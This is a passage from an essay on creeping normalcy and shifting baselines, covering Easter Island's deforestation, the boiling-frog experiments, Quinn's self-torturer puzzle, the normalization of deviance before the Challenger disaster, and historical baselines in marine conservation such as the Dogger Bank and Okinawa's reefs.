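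There is now good evidence that the climate did change. In *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction* (2025), Stein, Curtin and colleagues analysed hydrogen in the wax of ancient leaves from a lake and a wetland. They estimate that between 1550 and 1720 the island received 600–800 mm less rain a year than in the previous three centuries. The drought overlaps with the period when the islanders stopped building statues, which Diamond blamed on deforestation. Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025) presents the result as a story of people adapting to a drier climate.

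### People or rats

Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo, the archaeologists who have argued longest against Diamond's account, also dispute how the forest disappeared. The first settlers brought Polynesian rats, which eat palm nuts. In *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui* (2025), Hunt and Lipo calculated that the rats could have multiplied to 11.2 million within 47 years, and that palms could not have regenerated once rats were eating 95% of the seeds. The population figure is a modeled possibility, and actual numbers may have been lower.

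Hunt and Lipo think rats and human clearing together caused the deforestation, and Binghamton University, where Lipo works, says the rats may have played the greater part. Other researchers, including Mieth and Bork in 2010, have argued that the rats' role was negligible compared with people's. One argument for this view was that islanders had turned to eating rats once better food ran out. Hunt and Lipo reply that rat remains at one excavated site, Anakena, fell by 93% over time, whereas a growing reliance on rats should have made them more common.

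Diamond defends his account in a reply that The Idiot Tracker's *Jared Diamond dismantles Lynas* (2011) quotes with approval. He disputes Hunt and Lipo's main conclusions, including the blame they put on rats and their view that European contact caused the collapse. The exchange came well before the genome study, and the evidence since then has mostly favoured Hunt and Lipo on the population. Both sides accept that people cleared forest, but they disagree about how much of the tree loss people caused.

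The rats would have made the decline even harder to see at first, because adult palms would have stood for decades while few seedlings grew up to replace them. Meanwhile the forest would have looked healthy, much as Australia's vegetation did to its first colonists. The problem is closer to Diamond's invisible cause than to a trend hidden by noise, though anyone who found gnawed nuts and looked for seedlings could have worked out what was happening.

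### What remains of the example

Marshall (2026) reviews the recent research in *What really happened on Easter Island?* and concludes that the theory of a self-inflicted collapse before 1722 has become increasingly hard to defend. The island did lose nearly all its trees. This took several centuries, long enough for many generations to have grown up with less forest than their grandparents knew.

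Easter Island therefore remains a plausible setting for generational amnesia, but it has lost most of its value as a warning. If no collapse followed, the island is not evidence that people who get used to a slow decline will end in ruin. The islanders may not even have seen the loss of the forest as a decline. Diamond thought of the forest as a source of canoes, rollers and rope, but Lipo told Marshall that the palms were "big, floppy things" and useless for making canoes. A family that replaced palms with a garden may have thought its land had improved. People today can regard the extinction of a palm species as a loss, but nobody knows whether the islanders saw it that way.

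The general idea doesn't depend on Easter Island. Short-term fluctuations can hide a slow decline whatever happened there, and the experiments on change blindness and the studies of fishers are separate evidence that people can miss a decline or never learn of it. Easter Island was supposed to add a complete historical example, from the first unnoticed losses to the final disaster, but it no longer provides one.

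### What real frogs do

Writers often illustrate creeping normalcy with the story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in cool water as it slowly heats to boiling. It goes back to German physiologists' nineteenth-century experiments on the nervous system.

In 1869, while searching for the location of the soul, Friedrich Goltz heated water from 17.5 to 56 °C in about ten minutes. A frog whose brain he had removed stayed put. An intact frog became uneasy at 25 °C and grew increasingly agitated. An account quoted in Today I Found Out's *Will a Frog Actually Allow Itself to be Boiled Alive* describes it as "vainly struggling to get out" until it died at 42 °C. So the intact frog noticed the heat early and died because it could not leave.

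Other researchers heated the water much more slowly and got a different result. In 1872 Heinzmann took 90 minutes to heat it from about 21 to 37.5 °C and reported that a normal frog did not try to escape. Three years later Carl Fratscher warmed a frog from 20 to 38 °C over two and a quarter hours, or about 0.13 °C a minute. It stayed where it was and eventually stopped breathing. When he sped up the heating partway through another trial, the frog became very agitated and tried to get out. William Sedgwick concluded in 1888 that the heating rate explained the disagreement. Around 40 °C is enough to kill a frog, so none of these frogs sat still until the water boiled.

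Modern biologists mostly reject the story. Victor Hutchison, a zoologist at the University of Oklahoma, said in 2002 that when researchers heat the water by about 1 °C a minute, frogs become increasingly active and jump out if they can. A frog dropped into boiling water dies. But 1 °C a minute is more than seven times the heating rate in Fratscher's slow trials, so Hutchison's observation does not directly contradict their results. The rate of heating affects many animals, including humans. *Adapting to the Heat* (Cohen, 2016) describes research in California that found fruit fly larvae respond differently to fast and slow rises in temperature.

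In experiments published in 2020, Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho heated bullfrogs at between 0.17 and 0.87 °C a minute in a dry container that they could leave. All 15 normally hydrated frogs left, at an average body temperature of 35.9 °C, and the heating rate did not affect the temperature at which they left. At these speeds, at least, the bullfrogs behaved as if they had a fixed limit, contrary to the boiling-frog story, in which a frog heated slowly enough does not escape. Of 15 severely dehydrated frogs, eight stayed in the container and died.

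## Accepting a series of small changes that are noticed

People can notice every step of a decline and still agree to each one. Writers often call this creeping normalcy too, but it needs a different remedy from a decline that people overlook. A longer record can help someone who has missed a trend because of yearly fluctuations, but it does little for a smoker who knows how many cigarettes she has smoked and what they do to her lungs, yet sees no reason to refuse the next one. Diamond's scheme makes the same distinction, between failing to perceive a problem and failing to try to solve it.

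### Quinn's self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. At the start of each week he may try out all the settings, and the dial then returns to where it was. He then either leaves it there or moves it up one setting and receives $10,000. He may never move it back.

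The puzzle comes from four premises:

1. The man cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next.
2. He cares only about having more money and less pain.
3. At every setting he therefore prefers to move up one, because he gains $10,000 and feels no worse.
4. He prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million, because setting 1,000 is so painful that he would return all the money to be free of it.

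If he acts on the third premise every week, he reaches the top of the dial in about 19 years and wishes he had never started. He prefers each setting to the one before it, yet he prefers the first to the last. Philosophers call such preferences intransitive, and the standard theory of rational choice treats them as a mistake. But it is hard to say which preference he should give up.

The man has no trouble with perception or memory, because his weekly trials let him feel setting 1,000 before he earns his first $10,000. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman compare him with an amnesiac who faces the same choices but forgets the earlier ones. The amnesiac blames his pain on an accident and does not expect another offer. Both men end up in agony, but only Quinn's seems to have acted irrationally. A note of the dial's original setting might save the amnesiac,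 but Quinn's man already knows where the dial started.

### A stopping point fixed in advance

Quinn proposes that the man decide at the outset where he will stop, and then stop there. Suppose he chooses setting 300, where he will have $3 million and bearable pain. When he gets there he will prefer 301, but he knew he would when he made the plan. In Quinn's view, a reasonable strategy that correctly anticipated the facts, including the man's later preferences, "still binds". He may change the plan if he learns something new, but not merely because he wants the next $10,000.

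Tenenbaum and Raffman question why the plan should be so binding. If a woman plans to stop at 25 but changes her mind and stops at 26, she is $10,000 richer and feels no worse, so it is hard to say what she did wrong.

White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that Quinn's solution doesn't cover a man who never makes a plan. He assumes he will stop before the pain gets too bad, takes the money every week and ends up at setting 1,000. He has broken no plan, but he has plainly gone wrong. White argues that he should have followed a plan that would have been reasonable to make, whether or not he made one.

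Tenenbaum and Raffman think the mistake lies in the whole series of choices, not in any one of them. A life without too much pain is a vague goal, like writing a good book. A writer can skip any one minute of work without ruining the book, but can't skip them all. The writer must therefore pass up the more attractive option often enough, though no particular occasion is essential.

These philosophers disagree about why going to 1,000 is irrational, but White accepts that planning ahead is sensible practical advice. A plan can still fail if the person abandons it, so some people arrange for outside help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of a worker who signs up for automatic retirement deposits in a scheme that charges a penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave.

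### Whether the steps are really indistinguishable

Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005) argue in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making* that the first premise contradicts the fourth. If setting 0 is painless and every setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 must be painless too. For setting 1,000 to be painful, at least one setting must feel different from the one before.

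This can be true even if the man's senses are imperfect. Voorhoeve and Binmore compare him to a meter that displays only whole kilovolts. If the voltage rises in tiny steps, the meter shows 0 for a long time, then changes to 1 at one step. The man could look for similar changes by recording how each setting feels on many occasions. He might report no discomfort 82% of the time at setting 10 and 81% of the time at setting 11.

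In practice, he would struggle to find such differences. Suppose the share of occasions on which he reports great pain rises evenly from 0% at setting 0 to 100% at setting 1,000, or by 0.1 percentage points a step. Near the middle of the dial, he would need about 3.9 million reports from each of two neighbouring settings to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold of two standard errors. For settings 100 steps apart, he would need about 400 from each.

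Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that the puzzle arises even when people can tell the steps apart. Most people would accept a slight increase in pain for a large sum, but most would not accept lifelong agony for any sum. This version is closer to ordinary life, where people often feel each step.

Voorhoeve and Binmore explain this version by a shortcut that the psychologist Amos Tversky found in experiments. When people compare two options, they tend to ignore a difference that looks small and decide on one that looks large. Suppose an employer ignores one-point differences between these job applicants:

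| Applicant | Intelligence | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 |
| B | 3 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

The employer prefers A to B and B to C, both times because of experience. Between A and C, the differences in experience and intelligence are both too large to ignore, so an employer who cares most about intelligence chooses C. In the same way, the self-torturer ignores the extra pain at each step but finds it decisive when he compares the first setting with the last. Voorhoeve and Binmore think rational people would revise their preferences once they saw where ignoring small differences was leading them.

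### The step that is not worth taking

Defenders of the standard theory reject the third premise, that the next setting is always better. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, compares this premise to the claim that removing one grain never turns a heap of sand into something else. That claim sounds right for every grain but must be false for at least one, even if nobody can say which.

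Elson illustrates this with a formula in which the money from each setting adds 5 units of benefit, while the total harm from the pain is about 1.333 raised to the power of the setting number. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show how a good bargain can turn into a bad one.

| Setting | Benefit of the money | Cost of the pain | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.0 | 4.2 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 17.5 | 32.5 |
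| 11 | 55.0 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| 15 | 75.0 | 73.1 | 1.9 |
| 16 | 80.0 | 97.3 | −17.3 |

The best place to stop is setting 10. Moving on to 11 loses only 0.8 units, whereas moving from 15 to 16 loses 19.2. Whenever benefits and drawbacks change smoothly, the first steps past the best point do little harm, so they are the easiest to excuse.

Smoking may not fit this pattern. Tenenbaum and Raffman consider the possibility that each cigarette carries a small, independent chance of causing cancer. If the chance were one in 500,000, a person who smoked 20 a day for 40 years would smoke 292,000 cigarettes and have a 44% chance of cancer. But each cigarette would involve the same risk and the same pleasure as the last, so there would be no best point to stop. On the standard theory, a smoker with stable preferences should then smoke either always or never. Tenenbaum and Raffman find it odd to call someone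 irrational for smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting.

Even if a best setting exists, the man may not be able to find it. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that the man can't learn what it is like to live with that pain and that much money by trying a setting briefly. Budolfson therefore advises him to keep going until he can tell that he has passed the best point, and then stop.

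In Elson's example this advice works well if the man realises his mistake at setting 11, but by 16 he is already worse off than when he started. The advice also depends on him judging the pain by a steady standard. People who tweeted about the weather stopped remarking on extreme temperatures that still lowered their mood. A man who responds to pain in the same way could go far past the best setting without thinking that anything had changed. A limit he sets in advance may be in the wrong place, but he can still apply it after his standard has slipped.

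Groups can face the same problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues that a community could ruin its environment even if all its members wanted the same things. One more month of producing luxuries makes no significant difference to anyone's health, but decades of it may.

### The railway that nobody voted to close

In most communities people are also affected by each other's choices. The economist Alfred Kahn (not the Kahn who interviewed Houston's schoolchildren) described one result in a 1966 article, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The line lost too much revenue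 and closed in May 1959, to the dismay of commuters.

A traveller who drove to Ithaca on a sunny day chose between a car and a train for one journey, and nobody had asked whether the town should have a railway. Residents may also have valued the train on days when they did not use it, because they could take it in a snowstorm, but the railway earned nothing from that.

Suppose that 10,000 residents would each pay $20 a year on top of their fares to keep the train as a back-up, and that the line loses $150,000 a year. Their combined $200,000 would more than cover the loss, so they would gain by keeping the line. Yet a resident who bought a few extra tickets would spend money without saving it. Unlike Quinn's self-torturer, who can stop by himself, a commuter who foresees the closure can't prevent it alone.

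Living Economics' *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* recommends offering people the full range of alternatives as one big choice. People buy single journeys in a market, so a government would have to put the larger choice to voters, and it may fail to do so because it lacks foresight or because special interests pressure it.

Futility Closet describes the closure as an outcome that no one preferred, but the commuters' dismay is not enough to show this. People can regret losing a train without being willing to pay for it. If residents would have paid only $10 a year each to keep the line, it would have cost more than it was worth to them, and closing it would have been reasonable. A vote on a tax to support the railway would have been better evidence of what they wanted.

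### How damaged seals became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart after launch in January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in a joint of a booster rocket. Engineers had seen hot gas erode these seals on earlier flights. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *System Effects* that the engineers came to accept the damage through a process she calls the normalization of deviance. She told Times Higher Education that behaviour which looks deviant to outsiders can become normal inside an organisation.

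When engineers found damage, they reviewed it, formally accepted the risk and launched again. If the shuttle came back, the damage it had survived became part of the standard for judging the next case. Flights with little or no erosion often followed a bad one, which convinced the engineers that they understood the problem. They attributed some unusually severe damage to circumstances unlikely to recur. Eventually erosion was so common that they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers had used heat-resistant putty as extra protection, and that the safe returns made their repairs seem to work.

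Small accepted changes can add up to a large change in a standard. Suppose reviewers accept erosion up to 20% deeper than the worst a shuttle has already survived. Each time a shuttle survives erosion at that limit, the limit rises by another 20%. After five such increases, it is about two and a half times the original (1.2^5 ≈ 2.49), although reviewers never approved an increase of more than 20% at once.

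The safe returns were also weaker evidence than they seemed. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before *Challenger*'s last launch. If every launch had carried a 4% risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row (0.96^24).

Vaughan also blames schedule pressure and the structure of NASA, the US space agency. Senior officials and safety staff relied on the project engineers for information, so their reviews tended to confirm what the engineers had already decided. Newcomers who objected learned that this was how NASA did things. But NASA did stop flights to repair clearly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct, so its staff had not become indifferent to risk in general.

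The presidential commission that investigated the accident put more of the blame on individual managers. It found that they had kept problems from their superiors and taken growing risks, apparently "because they got away with it the last time". Vaughan replies that everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings, so managers' secrecy cannot explain why the flights continued. She also denies that anyone was playing "Russian roulette", since the engineers' analysis had convinced them that it was safe to fly (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*).

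Astronomy magazine reports that, before Vaughan's 1996 book on the launch, the leading explanation was groupthink, in which people put harmony ahead of criticism. Engineers from an outside firm had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather, and NASA staff may have discounted them as outsiders. These warnings do not fit Vaughan's account well, since some of the people who knew the seals best had not come to see the launch as safe. Normalization may still explain why the engineers had to prove that the launch was dangerous, rather than managers having to prove that it was safe.

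In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, after foam struck it. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and the investigators explained the accident much as Vaughan had explained *Challenger*. She worked on the investigation as a researcher and writer, so their agreement is not independent support. Both flights also ended in disaster, so to find out how dangerous it is to get used to small faults, researchers would also need to count the faults that engineers accepted and that never caused harm.

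After *Challenger*, NASA began recording every anomaly and tracking trends, but this did not prevent the *Columbia* accident. Its new central safety office lacked the direct authority the commission had recommended, and local safety offices got their money from the programmes they oversaw. The *Columbia* investigators called for a technical authority with separate funding and no responsibility for the schedule, so that someone who saw the damage could also refuse a launch.

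### Comparing the first state with the last

For a real decline, it helps to ask whether people would object if they saw the first and last states side by side, and whether they could have stopped along the way. The comparison keeps people from ignoring the change one small difference at a time. Tenenbaum and Raffman observe that a self-torturer who could choose only once among all the settings would never choose the highest.

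| Case | Would they object to the last state? | Could they have stopped? | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn's self-torturer | Yes, by definition | Yes, in any week | A limit fixed in advance |
| Ithaca's commuters | Probably, if the train was worth its cost to them | Only together | A vote on whether to pay for the railway |
| NASA's engineers | Probably, if they had compared the latest damage with the original design standard | Yes, but the schedule and the review system made it harder | A fixed standard and an independent power to refuse launches |
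| Key West's fishing tourists | Unknown, because nobody asked them | They could stay at home, but not bring back the groupers alone | Old photographs, together with fishing limits |

The comparison has to include what people gained. Anyone who considers only the pain at setting 300 will object to it, but the self-torturer has also gained $3 million. Ithaca's commuters lost a train but gained faster journeys by car.

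The answer may also depend on who gives it. People who lived through the whole change may have stopped objecting because their standards slipped, or because they learned that the new state is better than they feared. People who know only the first state may object to anything unfamiliar. Asking both groups can reveal that a standard has moved, but not which group is right.

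## Choosing the right baseline and the cost of a wrong one

A baseline that has moved is not necessarily wrong. *On positive shifting baselines and the importance of optimism*, an editorial in the conservation journal *Oryx*, points out that people in most countries now find it hard to imagine denying women the vote. Earlier generations thought denying it was normal, and few people today would want to return to that baseline.

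Suppose a bay once held 200,000 tonnes of cod and now holds 20,000, and a local fisher considers 20,000 enough. She could have several reasons, and not all of them are mistaken.

| Why she accepts 20,000 tonnes | What she thinks about the other 180,000 | What might change her mind |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the past | She has never heard of them | The old figure |
| An updated factual belief | The water is now too warm for them | Evidence that the bay could still support them |
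| A changed value | She cares less about cod than her grandparents did | An argument about what matters |
| An adaptive preference | There is no point in wanting them | A realistic chance of getting them back |

An adaptive preference is a want that someone has adjusted to what is available. Aesop's fox, for example, decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Adjusting this way can spare people frustration, but it makes their contentment poor evidence that they are well off. A fisher who has adjusted her wants may know exactly how many cod there used to be, so an archive would not help her.

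Researchers who rely on surveys can easily confuse an adaptive preference with a changed value, because in both cases people know about the past and say they are satisfied. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to make the better state available, or at least convince people that it was possible, and see whether they started to want it.

McClenachan and Neal (2023), in *Forgotten whales, fading codfish*, studied how lobster fishers in Maine imagine a recovered sea. The fishers remembered plentiful cod in the 1970s and 1980s, and a varied fishery that was open to them. But they doubted they would get access to the cod even if the fish returned. Someone with that doubt might stop hoping for more cod, either because their preferences have adapted to what they expect to get, or because they reasonably judge that others would benefit.

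### Why no date is privileged

Parts of the Dogger Bank, a large sandbank in the North Sea, contain peat that formed when the area was dry land, according to *Supplementary Advice on Conservation Objectives for Dogger Bank Special Area of Conservation* (2022) from the Joint Nature Conservation Committee (JNCC), which advises the UK government on nature. No one proposes making the bank dry land again, so anyone who wants to restore it has to choose a later state as the baseline and justify that choice.

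Ecosystems and the climate keep changing. Alagona, Sandlos and Wiersma (2012) argue in *Past Imperfect* that people therefore cannot simply re-establish an earlier ecosystem. Restoration also cannot bring back extinct species such as the Caribbean monk seal and the Japanese sea lion.

A common baseline is nature before people disturbed it, but in many places no such state existed when Europeans arrived. Alleway and colleagues note that Indigenous peoples in North America and Australia have harvested shellfish sustainably for more than 10,000 years. They describe how colonisers used the idea of pristine nature to justify taking land, by portraying the people who lived there as primitive, lazy or destructive. Conservationists who treat nature as healthiest without people can harm these communities again by leaving them out of the history of their own homelands.

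People can also mistake a managed landscape for a wild one. *Recovering what?*, by Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill, cites a survey of visitors to England's Peak District National Park in which 75% gave the naturalness of the heather moorland as a key reason for coming, though grazing, burning and cutting had shaped it.

*Anthropocene baselines* (2015) proposes that managers of heavily altered ecosystems look beyond historical limits and adopt new reference points that both society and nature can sustain. That would avoid wasting money on impossible restorations. But if managers base their reference points only on what seems achievable now, they risk lowering the standard each time the ecosystem gets worse, which is what Pauly warned about.

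They can avoid this by using the past to measure a loss without promising to reverse all of it. Alagona and colleagues take roughly this position, treating history as essential information but not as an exact template. If warmer water means the bay can now support only 60,000 tonnes of cod, managers can set that as their target and still report that it is 30% of the original stock. People can then argue about whether 60,000 tonnes is ambitious enough, knowing that it is 140,000 tonnes below the original stock.

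In southern Australia, for example, few people knew that oyster reefs had once been extensive until researchers documented their loss. Governments and private donors then paid to restore some of the reefs, and Alleway and colleagues expected more than 40 shellfish reef projects across five states by 2023. The projects aim to recover part of the habitat and its benefits, not to restore the whole coastline.

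The right date also depends on the question. Researchers need evidence from before the trawlers arrived to find out what trawling did to a seabed, but they can start from the year of a trawling ban to find out whether the ban worked. Neither date determines how many fish people should aim for. *Beyond Baselines* argues that value judgements enter into decisions about both what past ecosystems looked like and whether to reconstruct them.

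### When a recovery looks like an invasion

A low baseline can make a recovering species seem too numerous. Suppose that a coast had 100,000 seals before people hunted them, 2,000 when today's residents were children and 20,000 now. The population is still 80% below its level before hunting, but residents who use their childhood as the baseline see ten times as many seals as they consider normal.

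*Lifting baselines to address the consequences of conservation success* (Roman, Dunphy-Daly and colleagues, 2015) describes several recoveries. Fewer than 300 humpback whales lived off Western Australia in 1968, and the population later grew to 26,000. Hunters may have left as few as 20 northern elephant seals alive in the nineteenth century, and there are now more than 200,000. Of 92 marine mammal populations in one analysis, 42% were increasing and 10% were decreasing.

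Grey seals once formed large colonies along the east coast of North America, according to early explorers' logs and the remains of Native Americans' meals. Hunting and government bounties nearly eliminated them from the area around Cape Cod, Massachusetts, where people rarely saw one in the 1980s. One colony in the region had six pups in 1990 and 2,095 in 2008. Some people who grew up on Cape Cod regard the seals as an invasive species and blame them for poor fishing and for attracting white sharks. In 2011 someone illegally shot six seals.

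Grey seals in eastern Canada have increased about fifteenfold since 1977, and a Senate committee proposed killing 70,000 of them to help fish stocks recover. Roman and colleagues say the committee produced no evidence that the seals had caused the stocks to collapse.

They want conservationists to help the public lift its baseline, partly by explaining how numerous these animals used to be. The baseline has already risen for elephant seals on the US Pacific coast. Many older biologists would have found a sighting memorable early in their careers, but for residents today sightings are ordinary.

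Knowing the history might not end the conflict on Cape Cod, however. A fisherman could accept that seals lived there for thousands of years and still want fewer of them because they take fish he depends on for a living. Roman and colleagues also recommend working out the costs and benefits of removing troublesome animals, which addresses his complaint more directly. Their evidence about residents' views is mostly examples, and they did not test whether people who know about the old colonies are more tolerant of the new ones.

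People can accept even dangerous animals. Hunters had nearly exterminated American alligators by the 1960s, but there are now millions, and people in Florida generally view them favourably. In Wyoming, 61% of residents supported the recovery of grizzly bears around Yellowstone if it came with education and measures to reduce conflict.

### What reef decline is worth to people in Okinawa

Soga and Gaston suggest that shifted baselines lead to further damage, which lowers people's standards again. This can happen only if people's beliefs about the past affect what they do or support.

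McClenachan, Matsuura and colleagues (2018) tested part of that link in *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation*. In an online survey, they asked 422 residents of Okinawa, Japan, how the coral reefs had changed over the previous ten years. They counted people as having noticed a decline in reef health if they reported no increase in coral or in the number, variety or size of fish, and either a large fall in at least one of these or smaller falls in at least two. About two-thirds of respondents had noticed a decline by this definition.

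Each respondent also chose several times among three possible futures. Two included a protected area, with a monthly cost and effects such as 15% or 30% more coral. The third cost nothing, but the reef got worse. By varying the costs and effects, the researchers could estimate how much people would pay for protection.

People who had noticed a decline said they would pay $256.80 a year for a protected area, compared with $102.50 for those who had not. The exact amounts are doubtful because the payments were hypothetical and different versions of the model gave different results. If two-thirds of people would pay $257 and the rest $103, the average would be about $206, but the researchers' main model put it at $164.

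The cause of the difference is also unclear, because the researchers did not assign people their beliefs. People who already cared about reefs may have both given them more attention and been willing to pay more. Jones and colleagues' later survey about British birds has the same weakness. In Okinawa, the difference was mostly in support for a protected area in general, and less in how much people valued particular improvements, which would make sense if some respondents simply favoured conservation.

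McClenachan and colleagues offer another explanation, loss aversion, the tendency to care more about a loss than about a gain of the same size. Someone who remembers a healthier reef may see a protected area as recovering something lost, while someone who does not may see it as a gain. If so, telling people about the reef's past should increase what they will pay. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of respondents the reef's history.

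The question also covered only ten years, so a person could have correctly reported a recent decline without knowing anything about the reef in 1950.

### Targets for the Dogger Bank

Officials' baselines may matter more than the public's, because officials set the targets. *Conservation targets in marine protected area management suffer from shifting baseline syndrome* (Plumeridge and Roberts, 2017) compares the conservation objectives for the Dogger Bank with the bank's history. Its main sources are government inquiries between 1866 and 1893 that printed fishermen's testimony word for word.

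About 20 years after trawlers arrived, one fish merchant said that boats that used to catch 150 or 200 stone of halibut in a day might now fish for six days to catch 100, a fall of 89–92% in the daily catch. In 1840 a single vessel could catch 1.2 tonnes of halibut in a day. Between 2006 and 2009, all recorded vessels together landed an average of 2.1 tonnes a year.

Cod landings fell by 98%, from 5,287 tonnes in 1913 to about 114 tonnes a year in 2006–2009. But the recent figure covers only the waters around the British part of the bank and omits catches that foreign boats landed abroad. Landings also depend on what fleets are trying to catch. Elsewhere in the paper, Plumeridge and Roberts estimate that cod abundance has fallen by 84% since 1913.

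The witnesses were not neutral either. Line fishermen wanted Parliament to restrict trawling, so they had a reason to exaggerate, and in the 1866 report several trawlermen described the bank as swarming with fish. By 1893, though, trawlermen were complaining too. One said that a steam trawler towing its net over 300 miles of ground caught no more than a tenth of what a small sailing boat used to take in two or three hours. The percentages are rough, but the decline was almost certainly severe.

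The officials responsible for the bank did not use this history. In 2012 JNCC assessed its condition from data less than ten years old. An intergovernmental group planning fishing rules said it lacked information about what condition to aim for, and took recent surveys as its baseline. The Dutch objective was to maintain the sandbank's area and improve its quality, with no target for how good it should become. Plumeridge and Roberts conclude that these objectives were too modest, and criticize them for mostly covering the seabed and ignoring the fish.

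This is good evidence that officials worked from a late baseline, but weaker evidence that the baseline caused the modest objectives. The bank qualified for protection under European law as a type of sandbank, so officials might have concentrated on the seabed even if they had read all the testimony.

Later events suggest that the baseline was not the main obstacle to a trawling ban. In June 2022 the UK government banned bottom trawling throughout its protected part of the bank, under legal pressure from conservation groups, according to Mongabay's *Wind farms join bottom trawlers and oil rigs in a protected North Sea sandbank* (2026). The *Dogger Bank SAC Decision Document*, published by the MMO, which regulates fishing in English waters, cites a legal duty to prevent habitats from deteriorating, which a government can fulfil without knowing how many halibut there were in 1840.

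The baseline still affects when people will consider the bank recovered. JNCC now aims to restore the bank's seabed communities, which consist largely of worms, small crustaceans, shellfish and brittle stars. It expects them to take two to ten years to recover from trawling. But Mongabay reports that horse mussels, which can live for 50 years, once built dense reefs on the North Sea's sandbanks, and that trawling has largely eliminated them from this one. Officials could meet their target within a decade even if the bank still had no mussel reefs or large halibut.

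They may also have good reasons not to restore the bank to its condition in 1840. Developers have already installed more than 100 of 277 planned wind turbines in the British protected area. Someone who knows the bank's whole history might still think the clean electricity is worth the damage to the seabed. That judgment depends on values, but people need the history to know what they are giving up.

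### Seeing a recovery too soon

People can also overestimate how much a new law has achieved. For *Shifted baselines and the policy placebo effect in conservation* (2018), Lovell, Johnson and colleagues interviewed 40 fishers and divers on the Caribbean islands of Montserrat, Antigua and Barbuda in January 2016. Those with over 30 years' experience typically named six kinds of animal as depleted, while those with under 15 years typically named one or none.

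Experienced people have had longer to see declines, but another question largely avoided this problem by asking everyone how abundant five kinds of animal, including lobster and grouper, were that month. People with more than 30 years' experience typically called them rare, and the others called them common. They were describing the same sea at the same time, so the difference probably reflects what each group was comparing it with. However, the difference between the most and least experienced was only just statistically significant.

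Half of the interviewees also said that conservation efforts were increasing the number of turtles. Antigua and Barbuda had introduced a closed season for turtle hunting only three years earlier, and Montserrat its restrictions 14 years earlier. Green turtles take 35–50 years to produce a new generation, and hawksbills 20–40. Lovell and colleagues therefore thought these rules were unlikely to have increased the population yet. They called the mistaken impression of recovery a policy placebo effect.

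The generation times do not prove that the fishers were wrong. A hunting ban can increase numbers before any new generation matures, because hunters stop killing the turtles already there. Turtles might also become easier to see if they come closer to shore. To prove the fishers wrong, the researchers would need turtle counts from before and after the new rules.

The researchers had not expected the effect and did not design the interviews to explain it. Fishers may have reported a recovery because they hoped the government would lift the restrictions. The researchers also did not measure any consequences, but they suggested that people who think a species has recovered might lose interest in protecting it, or might trust the authorities more and support stronger measures. In a later essay for The Brooklyn Rail (2019), their co-author Loren McClenachan was less cautious and wrote that falsely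 identified gains limit an ecosystem's potential to recover, a claim the interviews can't support.

### Old records and new counts

Reconstructing the past from old records is the approach that has most clearly changed decisions. Besides the Australian oyster reefs and snapper, Alleway and colleagues describe a reconstruction of the Baltic cod stock before the Second World War, which gave managers a longer period from which to judge how much fishing the stock could sustain. These are selected successes, and the same authors say that most disciplines still make little use of historical information. According to a 2010 study cited in Undark's *Looking More Deeply Into the Past to Gauge the Planet's Future* (2020), only 15% of assessments of long-term population decline used data more than 100 years old.

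Long-term monitoring can stop a baseline from slipping further, as it seems to have done among England's bird managers. Regular counts would also show whether the Caribbean's turtles were really recovering. But a survey that starts now can't fill in what people failed to record earlier. As Plumeridge and Roberts point out, more sampling of the Dogger Bank would not help officials learn its condition before trawling.

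People also have to keep using the records. *Institutional amnesia pushes fish spawning aggregations towards extirpation* (2023) argues that research has focused on individuals and generations, although institutions set policy over long periods and should retain what their staff learn. An agency with a complete archive can still use last year's survey as its baseline if new employees never consult the archive.

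### Why talking to older people does not always help

Conversation between generations works against generational amnesia because somebody still has the missing knowledge. Lovell and colleagues cite a study by Johnson and Jackson of two other Caribbean islands, Curaçao and Bonaire, where fishers passed down stories of plentiful catches and their baselines had not shifted. Scuba divers there lacked these stories and had an unrealistically positive view of the reefs. Divers and fishers differ in other ways, so the stories may not fully explain the difference in their views.

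In personal amnesia, the older person has lost the knowledge too. Suppose a river once held 100 fish for every 20 it holds today, and elderly residents' memories have drifted halfway towards the present. They will tell their grandchildren that there used to be 60. The grandchildren will learn that the river has declined, but they will think it has lost two-thirds of its fish when it has lost four-fifths.

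Asking more elderly people won't correct this. Random errors would tend to cancel out, but if everyone's memories have drifted in the same direction, 50 people will agree on the wrong figure of 60, and their agreement will make it more convincing. Correcting it requires evidence that did not change along with the memories, such as a photograph, a diary or a catch log.

The chance to talk to people who remember an earlier state also ends when they die. Nobody alive remembers the Dogger Bank before trawling, so we can now learn about it only from the printed testimony of people who did.

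### Places to visit and facts to remember

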